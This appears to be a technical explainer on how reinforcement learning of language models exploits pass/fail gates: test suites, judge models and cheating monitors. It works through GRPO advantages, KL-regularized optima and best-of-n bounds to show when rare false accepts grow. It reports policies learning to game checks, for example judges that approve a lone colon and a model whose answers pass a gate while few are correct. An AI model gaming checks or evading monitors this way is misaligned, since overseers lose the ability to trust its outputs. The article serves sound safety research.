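# Pass/fail checks under optimization: how training finds what a classifier or judge misses

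## What is a pass/fail gate, and what counts as its error?

A pass/fail gate is a check that a language model's output must pass before it earns reward in training, or before developers keep it as an example for later training. A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then shapes how it uses that ability. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. There are too many answers for people to score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes training a reasoning model on 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers in total.

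So developers automate the check. A gate may be a classifier (a model trained to sort outputs into two bins), a judge model (a language model instructed to give a verdict), a written rule or a suite of software tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) represent the gate as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 0 or 1. They compare it with a hypothetical perfect checker, which is usually too expensive to use in training or impossible to build.

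The model being trained is the *policy*, and the model it started from is the *reference policy*. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, as measured by a trusted check that isn't used to train the policy. *Reward hacking* is when the reward used in training rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

### Where gates sit

The simplest gates check mathematics and code. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a fixed format, so that a rule could compare it with the known result, and ran the model's programs against prepared test cases. It didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large runs. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems reduce the reward to 0 or 1 for a similar reason, to make the checker harder to hack.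 Test suites vary greatly in how much they test. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises, and 105.4 in an extended version called MBPP+.

When no program can check whether an answer is right, a judge model can do so instead. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a language model instructed to reply with only 0 or 1, and rewards the policy only when the reply is 1.

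Safety checks often act as a veto on some other score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's scheme for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An answer with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its combined score is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline answers get intermediate safety scores, so the scheme acts as a pass/fail gate only for severe violations.

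Gates can also be used in sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which code first had to pass the tests. A judge model then checked each passing submission for cheating, and any submission it classified as a successful hack got zero reward. A gate that flags cheating or other forbidden conduct, rather than wrong answers, is a *monitor*. Many monitors base their verdict on a graded suspicion score. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a judge that scored outputs from 0 to 10, and they chose a threshold to turn the score into a flag.

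Some gates give no reward and only decide what goes into a training set. OpenAI's scheme uses a judge to remove unsafe answers from the examples the model trains on before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek generated candidate answers with a half-trained model and kept the best. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this stage produced about 800,000 samples, including material from other tasks. The examples a filter lets through can affect the model's behavior later in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing every cheating example before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

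### One training step with eight samples

Suppose the prompt asks for a short Python function and the gate is a small test suite. The policy writes eight programs, the group size Zhang used. Three are correct and five are wrong. The suite passes two of the correct programs and one wrong program that happens to handle the few inputs in the tests. It rejects the third correct program, which ran past a time limit, and the other four wrong ones. So three programs get reward 1 and five get reward 0.

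The most common algorithm for this kind of training, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), does not use those rewards directly. It compares each output with the others for the same prompt and computes a *group-relative advantage*, the weight that the output gets in the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The mean here is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Mroueh (2025) derives a simpler form of the formula for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If $p$ is the share of the group that passed, a pass has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a fail has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With $p = 3/8$, these are +1.29 and −0.77.

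| Programs | Truth | Gate's verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | good | pass | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| 3 | bad | pass | 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | good | fail | 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 5 to 8 | bad | fail | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The update then makes programs 1, 2 and 3 more likely and the other five less likely. Program 3 is reinforced exactly as strongly as the two correct programs because all three receive the same reward. As Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, training maximizes the probability of acceptance, which is the same however the accepted outputs divide into good and bad.

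How strongly training reinforces an output depends on how many of the other outputs pass. If program 3 had been the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the other seven would have had −0.38. On a hard prompt where nothing else passes, a wrongly passed program therefore gets about twice the advantage it would get alongside two correct ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

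Implementations vary a little. The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and would give weights of +1.21 and −0.72 here. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such checks, notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes the weights +0.625 and −0.375. Program 3 gets a positive weight in every version.

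Training often includes a counterweight, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy. For each output $y$ sampled from $\pi$ for a prompt $x$, we take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely $y$ is under $\pi$ than under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. For example, if the reference policy gave each of two answers half the time and the trained policy always gives one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A *KL budget* is the maximum divergence that a developer allows.

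Zhang used no penalty. DeepSeek used a small one and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from the starting model.

A developer can also search for outputs that score well without changing the model. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score:

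$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_k)$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyze best-of-n assuming that no two outputs tie. With a bare gate, ties are common because every passing output scores 1. Best-of-n then keeps one of the outputs that passed, if any did, and a larger $n$ only makes it more likely that at least one will. When the gate vetoes another score, as in OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness, best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring output that passed.

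### False accepts and false rejects

The eight programs already fill all four cells of the standard table.

| | Gate passes it | Gate rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | correct pass | *false reject* |
| **Bad output** | *false accept* | correct rejection |

Researchers have two opposite names for the bottom-left cell. Those who study answer verifiers count a pass as a "positive", so they call a wrong answer that passes a false positive. Egashira and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Zhang all use this convention. Those who build cheating detectors count an alarm as a positive, so they call cheating that the detector misses a false negative.

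Both usages are correct, but the same number means different things in the two literatures. Wong and colleagues set their monitors' thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of honest outputs in a validation set trigger the alarm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a 2% rate in the same sense, with the threshold set on honest passes by models before they had any training that rewarded hacking. Neither figure measures how much cheating gets through. *False accept* (a bad output that the gate passes) and *false reject* (a good output that it refuses) avoid this confusion, whatever the gate is for.

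They still leave open what "bad" means. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning. Passing it is a false accept if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters. Once the goal is settled, someone still has to find the true labels through an *audit*, which checks a sample of outputs with a slower method that people trust. The measured number of false accepts depends on how reliable the check used to identify them is. Zhang first counted as a false accept any program that passed the MBPP tests but failed the larger MBPP+ suite. An audit of all 2,821 such cases in the main experiment then confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them.

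False accepts also differ in whether a policy can exploit them. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if the verdict depends on nothing about the prompt or output except whether the output is correct, as when a program flips a tenth of verdicts at random. An error is systematic if it depends on what the prompt and output contain. Test suites err systematically because, as Zhang observes, the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

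A *blind spot* is a set of bad outputs that share a feature and that the gate reliably passes. Gupta and Joshi report one in a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy would seem to gain little from this blind spot, since it must nearly solve the problem to get within one of the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi also cite judge models that can approve a response consisting of a single colon, which any policy can write. An *exploitable error* is a false accept that, like this one, depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce.

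One design response is to refuse in case of doubt. A *fail-closed gate* rejects whenever it is uncertain, sees unfamiliar input or breaks down. The judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* has a small element of this, because its formula pays for a 1 and nothing else, so a garbled verdict counts as a fail. The price is more false rejects. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) takes another route and sends a safety judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge. (That paper uses "gate" for the confidence threshold that does the routing, a narrower sense than the one here.)

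### Two fractions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs before training, 900 good and 100 bad. The gate passes all 900 good outputs and 1 of the bad ones.

The *false-accept rate* is the fraction of bad outputs that pass, here 1 in 100, or 1%. It measures how well the gate catches bad outputs of the kind in the sample. The *bad share among passes* is the fraction of passed outputs that are bad, here 1 in 901, or about 0.11%. It measures how much of what training rewards, or of what a filter keeps, is bad.

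The bad share depends on the policy as well as the gate. Suppose a weaker policy produces 900 bad outputs and 100 good ones, and the same gate again misses 1% of the bad ones. It passes 9 bad outputs and 100 good ones, so the bad share is 8.3%, about 75 times higher than before. A bad share is therefore meaningful only for a stated policy at a stated time. Moya and colleagues call it the "hacked share" and track it separately from the probability of acceptance because both can rise together during training.

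The false-accept rate can change too. It stays constant when errors are random, but the 1% above is an average over the bad outputs this policy wrote. If the policy starts to write more of the bad outputs that the gate misses, the rate will rise even though the gate is the same.

For a developer who only wants to filter the outputs of a fixed model, 0.11% may well be good enough. But when training optimizes the policy to pass the same gate, that figure may not stay at 0.11%, because each update rewards the one bad output as if it were good and the next batch comes from the updated policy. In the literature, Gupta and Joshi found some runs that collapsed onto outputs their gate wrongly passed and others in which false accepts never grew.

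## Why does a hard gate steer the search toward what it misses?

A gate is usually combined with other rewards, and whether false accepts multiply during training depends heavily on what those rewards favor. In the Beam training, code had to pass tests and then get past a judge that looked for cheating. On a hard task, a cheating submission is more likely to pass the tests than an honest attempt, so the tests reward the cheating that the judge is meant to catch. A safety gate that vetoes a helpfulness score can create the same conflict if a forbidden answer would score higher than a permitted one.

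Call this other reward $r$. It pushes the policy toward forbidden outputs in general. The gate blocks most of them, so $r$ then pushes the policy toward the few that the gate misses. A standard formula gives the size of this effect.

### The optimum with a gate and a second reward

Suppose training maximizes the average reward $R$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

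The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of movement. A large $\beta$ holds the policy near the reference policy, and a small one lets it go further for the sake of reward. (The formulas leave out the prompt $x$, which stays fixed.)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

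$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A hard gate amounts to a reward of minus infinity for any output that fails, which makes that factor zero. The optimum with a gate and a second reward is therefore

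$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \times [\,y \text{ passes}\,] \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The policy in the earlier example produces 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and the gate passes all the good ones and one bad one. Among the outputs that pass, the odds of bad to good are 1 to 900. If the second reward is $\Delta$ higher for bad outputs than for good ones, those odds are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as high under the optimal policy.

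| $\Delta/\beta$ | Bad share with no gate | Bad share among passes with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 94% | 14% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 96% |

The gate helps a great deal in the upper rows and hardly at all in the last one. Logarithms make the reason plain. If the gate misses a fraction $m$ of bad outputs, then at the optimum

$$\ln\frac{\text{bad}}{\text{good}} = \ln\frac{100}{900} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \ln\frac{1}{m}$$

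The gate contributes only the last term, which is 4.6 for a 1% miss rate. Bad outputs become the majority at $\Delta/\beta = 2.2$ without the gate and at 6.8 with it. Cutting the miss rate tenfold raises that threshold by another 2.3. Since the term is fixed and $\Delta/\beta$ grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, any gate with $m$ above zero delays a bad majority but doesn't prevent it. To keep the bad share below 1% at $\Delta/\beta = 10$, the gate could miss only about 4 bad outputs in a million. A gate that also rejected half of the good outputs would make things slightly worse, adding 0.7 to the log-odds of bad.

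*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the second reward runs from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ can't exceed 1, so $\beta = 0.3$ would cap $\Delta/\beta$ at 3.3 and the bad share in the example at 3%. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of only 0.07 is enough to make most passing outputs bad.

A strong penalty can hurt performance, though. On the MathIR task, the model trained with $\beta = 0.3$ solved 21% of problems at least once in eight tries, against 82% for a method that rehearsed stored correct solutions instead. On PantryPlan, the model trained with the strong penalty did about as well as the rehearsal method (83% against 80%). So a developer can't set $\beta$ high and assume the policy will learn the task.

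Resetting the reference policy also weakens the penalty. If training reaches its optimum and the developer makes the result the new reference, the next optimum includes the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ twice. With $\Delta/\beta = 1$ per stage, which looks harmless for a single stage, the bad share in the example passes one half after seven stages and reaches 96% after ten. DeepSeek's reset schedule allowed up to 26 stages, although a real stage may not reach its optimum.

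These numbers assume that the missed output gets the same bonus as the bad outputs the gate catches, and it may well get less. If the violations with the largest bonuses are also the most blatant, the gate removes them and leaves milder ones with smaller bonuses. If $\Delta/\beta$ is 7 for a typical violation but only 3 for the one the gate misses, the bad share is about 2% instead of 55%. The reverse can also happen, because when the bonus varies across many missed outputs, the exponential factor favors those with the largest bonuses.

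### What a softer penalty changes

No training run uses an infinite penalty. When OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, a severe violation loses only the helpfulness score it would have had. If a flagged output loses a finite amount $P$, its weight at the optimum is multiplied by $e^{-P/\beta}$. Good outputs and missed violations aren't flagged, so their weights, and therefore the odds between them, don't depend on $P$.

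Here is the same example at $\Delta/\beta = 7$, with the shares of everything the policy writes:

| Treatment of flagged outputs | Good | Flagged violations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8% | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| Soft, $P/\beta = 5$ | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Soft, $P/\beta = 10$ | 45% | 0.2% | 55% |
| Hard gate | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Every row has about 1.2 missed violations for each good output, so a hard gate doesn't increase misses relative to good outputs any more than a soft penalty does. It removes the flagged violations that would otherwise have made up most of the policy's output, leaving only missed violations and good outputs.

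Under a hard gate, every violation that survives is one the check fails to flag. Under the softer of the two penalties, 40% of the remaining violations still raise a flag, so a developer who watches the flag rate can tell that something is wrong. Under the hard gate, the flag rate falls to zero even though 55% of the outputs are violations. That doesn't make the softer penalty safer, since it leaves more violations in total (67% of outputs).

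### Earlier statements of the idea

People worried about this before anyone trained language models with judges. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes what can happen when a designer penalizes a system's favorite bad plan. If the system ranks plan $X$ highest and the penalty covers $X$, the next best plan is often a near copy that falls just outside the penalty. In the article's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. As the programmers penalize each plan, the AI switches to cocaine, then to a drug that is on no list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the original reward probably rated the banned behavior highly, so it is likely to rate similar behaviors highly too.

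Arbital lists conditions for the problem: the system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, the space of options must be too large for anyone to list everything similar to a banned option, and the designer must lack an exact test of what is valuable. A ban on the center square in tic-tac-toe works because we can check every other square. A gate with no false accepts would also be an exact test, so the problem would not arise.

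The gated optimum differs from Arbital's story, in which the AI becomes more capable after each patch and thinks of new options. The formula for the optimum involves no growth in capability and can only reweight outputs that the reference policy already produces with some probability.

A commenter on the article objected that reasonable people would not build a system that maximizes something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design looks doomed. The reply was that advanced systems may end up maximizing something over a rich space whatever their designers intend. The commenter seems to have been too optimistic about designers, since a reward for passing tests, combined with a judge that cancels it for cheating, has roughly the form the commenter dismissed.

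Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, has two variants that bear on gates. In *extremal* Goodhart, a proxy tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at extreme values. A verdict of 0 or 1 has no extreme values, so this variant fits the second reward better than the gate. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with a different goal learns to satisfy the proxy. The second reward can have the same effect on a gate without an adversary, because training raises the probability of outputs that pass the gate and score well on $r$.

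Skalse and colleagues (2022), whose definition Moya and colleagues use, call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If any policy may be considered, a single false accept is enough to make a gate hackable. Suppose one policy always writes the one bad output that the gate accepts, and another writes good outputs 90% of the time and rejected ones otherwise. The gate passes the first policy 100% of the time and the second 90%, but their true rewards are 0 and 90%. Almost every real gate is therefore hackable. However, the definition does not cover whether training would move a policy from the second kind to the first, and under idealized conditions it would not.

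### When passing is the only reward

Without the second reward, the policy receives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then $\Delta$ is zero, and in the running example the odds among passes stay at 1 to 900 for every value of $\beta$.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the general proof and note that the result was already known. Write $A$ for the set of accepted outputs, $H$ for the bad ones among them, and $Z$ for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every accepted output has reward 1, so

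$$\frac{\pi^*(H)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)/Z}{e^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)/Z} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}$$

A hard gate gives every accepted output the same reward, so training boosts good and bad accepted outputs by the same factor. This moves probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones without changing the ratio of good to bad among the accepted ones. The same is true at every step of any update that multiplies each output's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

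Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing. A developer gets the same distribution by sampling from the reference policy and discarding the failures. Among all policies that always pass, it is the closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. In this ideal case, training against a gate is no more dangerous than filtering with it, and a bad share of 0.11% stays at 0.11%.

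Even if the share of passing outputs that are bad stays the same, the policy writes accepted bad outputs more often as its pass rate rises. If it passes 10% of the time at first and 1% of its passes are bad, it writes an accepted bad output once in 1,000 attempts. Once it always passes, it writes one in 100.

The result also applies to each prompt separately, and the bad share across all prompts can change a lot without violating it. For example, on an easy prompt 90% of outputs might pass and 0.1% of those passes be bad, while on a hard prompt 1% pass and half of those are bad. With equal numbers of attempts at each, the pooled bad share among passes is about 0.6%. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100%, the pooled share rises to 25%, even though the bad share for each prompt hasn't changed. Li and colleagues show that the pooled share rises whenever prompts with low pass rates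 tend to have high bad shares. In their setup, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points. The effect seems likely to be common, because when a policy can rarely solve a problem, lucky or dishonest passes make up more of its successes.

### How real training departs from the ideal

The most direct way to make the result fail is to add a reward that differs among accepted outputs. This reward can favor bad outputs without anyone intending it to. For example, a mild length penalty gives bad outputs a positive $\Delta$ if they are shorter than good ones, and at $\beta = 0.01$ a small $\Delta$ is enough to make the result fail.

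Gradient steps break it even when passing is the only reward. The usual update adjusts a model's parameters and doesn't multiply output probabilities by a common factor. Li and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single prompt where every output has its own adjustable score. For two accepted outputs with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a pass rate of $J$, following the gradient gives

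$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - J)$$

When two outputs both pass, the more probable one pulls further ahead, until nearly everything passes and the probabilities stop shifting. This comparison is between individual outputs, so a bad output can pull ahead even when most passes are good. Suppose one bad output that passes has a probability of 5% and fifty differently worded correct answers have 1% each. Correct answers are ten times as common in total, but the bad output pulls further ahead of each one. A trick that always takes the same form therefore has an advantage over correct answers that vary.

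Real models also share parameters across prompts, so an update made for one prompt changes the outputs for others. When the gate accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and when the gate rejects it, the update makes it less likely. The net effect can be an increase or a decrease, and Li and colleagues found both in a small model trained on multiplication.

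Developers often make the KL term very small or leave it out, as Zhang did. Without it, as Dymetman points out, every policy that always passes gets the same top score, including a policy that writes only the one output the check misses. The objective then doesn't determine the mix of outputs, which depends on the path that training takes.

A small KL term may not restore the ideal policy, because the model may be unable to represent it. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. The gate passes a sequence if its first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 sequences do. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the reference policy's mix over those nine. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on one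 sequence. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction for large models, not a guarantee.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes such collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only opposes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with weak regularization and equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated. This is compatible with the unchanged-mix result, because an optimum that keeps the reference policy's proportions is as lopsided as the reference policy.

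Collapse by itself doesn't favor bad outputs over good ones, but it makes the result on each prompt more extreme. If a policy ends up with only one output for a prompt, either none of its responses to that prompt are bad or all of them are.

A stronger KL term limits how far training can move the policy, but the guarantee is loose. Moya and colleagues prove that when training starts at the reference policy with pass rate $p_0$ and follows the exact gradient, the divergence never exceeds $(1 - p_0)/\beta$. A divergence of $K$ allows the probability of accepted bad outputs to change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. In the running example $p_0$ is 0.901, so even at $\beta = 1$, well above the values tested on the small Qwen model, the bound allows a change of 22 percentage points. The penalty also restricts only the size of the movement, so it would hold back a policy that was becoming more honest just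 as much.

### A condition for growth

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that determines which way the mix drifts when passing is the only reward and there is no KL term. They assume that the gate is fixed and has no false rejects, and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

Accepted outputs are either correct ($G$) or bad ($H$, called hacks), and the rest are rejected ($N$). Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are bad. For each group $S$, let $p_S = \Pr(S)$ and $\bar{s}_S = \nabla_\theta \ln p_S$, the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. The quantity to track is the log-odds of a hack against a correct output, $z = \ln(p_H/p_G)$, which rises exactly when $q$ does.

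If $g$ is the direction of the training update, then $z$ changes at the rate $(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot g$. In other words, hacks gain when the update helps them more than it helps correct outputs. The update is a mixture of the three group directions, toward both kinds of accepted output and away from rejected ones:

$$g = p(1-p)\left[(1-q)\,\bar{s}_G + q\,\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_N\right]$$

Write $d = \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G$ for the difference between the hack direction and the correct one. Substituting the update and collecting terms gives

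$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[\,d\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\|d\|^2\,\right]$$

and the bad share grows if and only if the bracket is positive. Here $d\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N)$ is the leakage and $q\,\|d\|^2$ is the hack bias.

*Hack bias* arises because hacks earn reward and so help steer the update. It is never negative, and it is proportional to the bad share, so growth in that share can cause further growth. *Leakage* measures a side effect of learning to be correct. It is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct outputs. This could happen if training teaches a model to aim its code closely at the tests and the hacks are aimed at them even more closely. Leakage is negative when those changes favor correct outputs over hacks, and it then works against hack bias.

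When a miss is rare, whether the bad share grows depends almost entirely on leakage, because hack bias is small. At a bad share of 1 in 901, hack bias is only about a thousandth of the squared distance between the two directions. If leakage is positive, the share grows however small it is at first, but if leakage is negative, it grows only once it exceeds a threshold. In the simplest case, where each group has one output with its own adjustable score, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so hacks gain only if they already make up more than half of the passes.

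Moya and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. In their main setting, leakage began at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, which puts the initial threshold at a bad share of 25%. When the bad share started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. When it started at 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell as reward kept rising, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. They then kept the starting share at 30% and altered the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage at +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. With leakage at −3, it improved throughout. Two gates with the same false-accept rate and initial bad share can therefore lead to opposite outcomes.

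Correctness can rise even as the bad share $q$ grows, because the pass rate $p$ is rising too. It falls only when the loss from the growing bad share outweighs the gain from more passes, that is, when $p\dot q > (1-q)\dot p$.

The condition is local because the directions change as the model changes. A positive bracket at one moment doesn't guarantee growth at the next. The simulation also used exact gradients, which no language model run has, so Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The gate checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds the gate accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The examples used to prepare the model had contained as many hacks as correct answers, so the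 run shows how quickly hacking can take over once it is common, but not how often a miss as rare as 1 in 901 would become that common.

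## How many samples, or how much drift, make a rare miss common?

For any gate and any training algorithm, we can calculate an upper bound on how common a given amount of optimization could make a miss. The bound depends on $\varepsilon$, the probability that the reference policy's answer to a prompt falls in the blind spot, and on how much selection or drift the developer allows.

### Best-of-n

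Best-of-n can return a blind-spot output only if one appears among its $n$ samples. Each sample is a blind-spot output with probability $\varepsilon$, so best-of-n returns one with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, whatever score is used to pick the winner. If the reference policy produces a blind-spot output once in 10,000 samples, best-of-100 returns one at most 1% of the time.

The worst case comes close to this ceiling while $n\varepsilon$ is small. If blind-spot outputs outrank everything else, best-of-n returns one whenever it draws one, which happens with probability

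$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ independent samples is 1% at $n = 100$ and 63% at $n = 10{,}000$. A rare miss therefore becomes common when $n$ gets near $1/\varepsilon$.

Under a bare gate, blind-spot outputs only tie with correct ones. They outrank correct ones when the gate serves as a veto on top of a second score and the violations it misses get a higher second score than any permitted answer. Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula for the cases in between. If a fraction $t$ of the reference policy's outputs score higher than the blind spot, best-of-n returns a blind-spot output with probability $(1-t)^n - (1-t-\varepsilon)^n$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and one output in 1,000 scores higher than the blind spot. Best-of-1,000 then returns a blind-spot output 3.5% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so only 0.003%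 of the time, because a sample that large almost always includes a higher-scoring output. If those higher-scoring outputs are good, more sampling eventually removes the problem.

Small values of $n$ can compound if a developer repeatedly trains the model on its best-of-$n$ winners. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned on best-of-$n$ outputs. If each round copied the best-of-$n$ distribution perfectly, $r$ rounds would be equivalent to best-of-$n^r$. Ten rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-1,048,576, which would raise the probability of a top-ranked blind spot from one in a million to 65%. A real round trains on a finite sample, though, and an output that rare may never appear in it.

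### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To compare best-of-n with training, we need its KL divergence from the reference policy. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, with the best-scoring outputs near 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so its divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

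For $n = 10{,}000$ this comes to 8.2 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes a continuous range of ranks, so that no single output has a noticeable probability. If the likeliest output has probability $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1, meaning the same output is unlikely to come up twice. At $n = 10{,}000$ that requires $\delta$ far below one in a hundred million, which is impossible for one-word answers but may hold for long free-form ones.

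Beirami and colleagues' counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The divergence is also bounded when selection uses a pass/fail check alone. If the reference policy passes with probability $p_0$, sampling until an output passes gives a divergence of at most $\ln(1/p_0)$ nats. In the running example, where 901 of 1,000 outputs pass, this limit is 0.10 nats for any $n$.

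*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound in a different way and extends it to related measures called Rényi divergences. The most extreme of these depends only on the output whose probability grows by the largest factor. For best-of-n, its bound is $\ln n$, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely, which gives the same $n\varepsilon$ ceiling as before.

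The last three columns below give the chance that best-of-n returns a blind-spot output that outranks everything else.

| $n$ | KL divergence (upper bound) | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100 | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000 | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 100% | 63% | 1% |
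| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 100% | 99.8% | 5.8% |

### What a KL budget allows

Training can move the policy in ways that best-of-n can't. Suppose a developer lets the policy drift up to $K$ nats from the reference policy. To find the largest probability $p$ that the blind spot could reach, we divide all outputs into the blind spot and everything else. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

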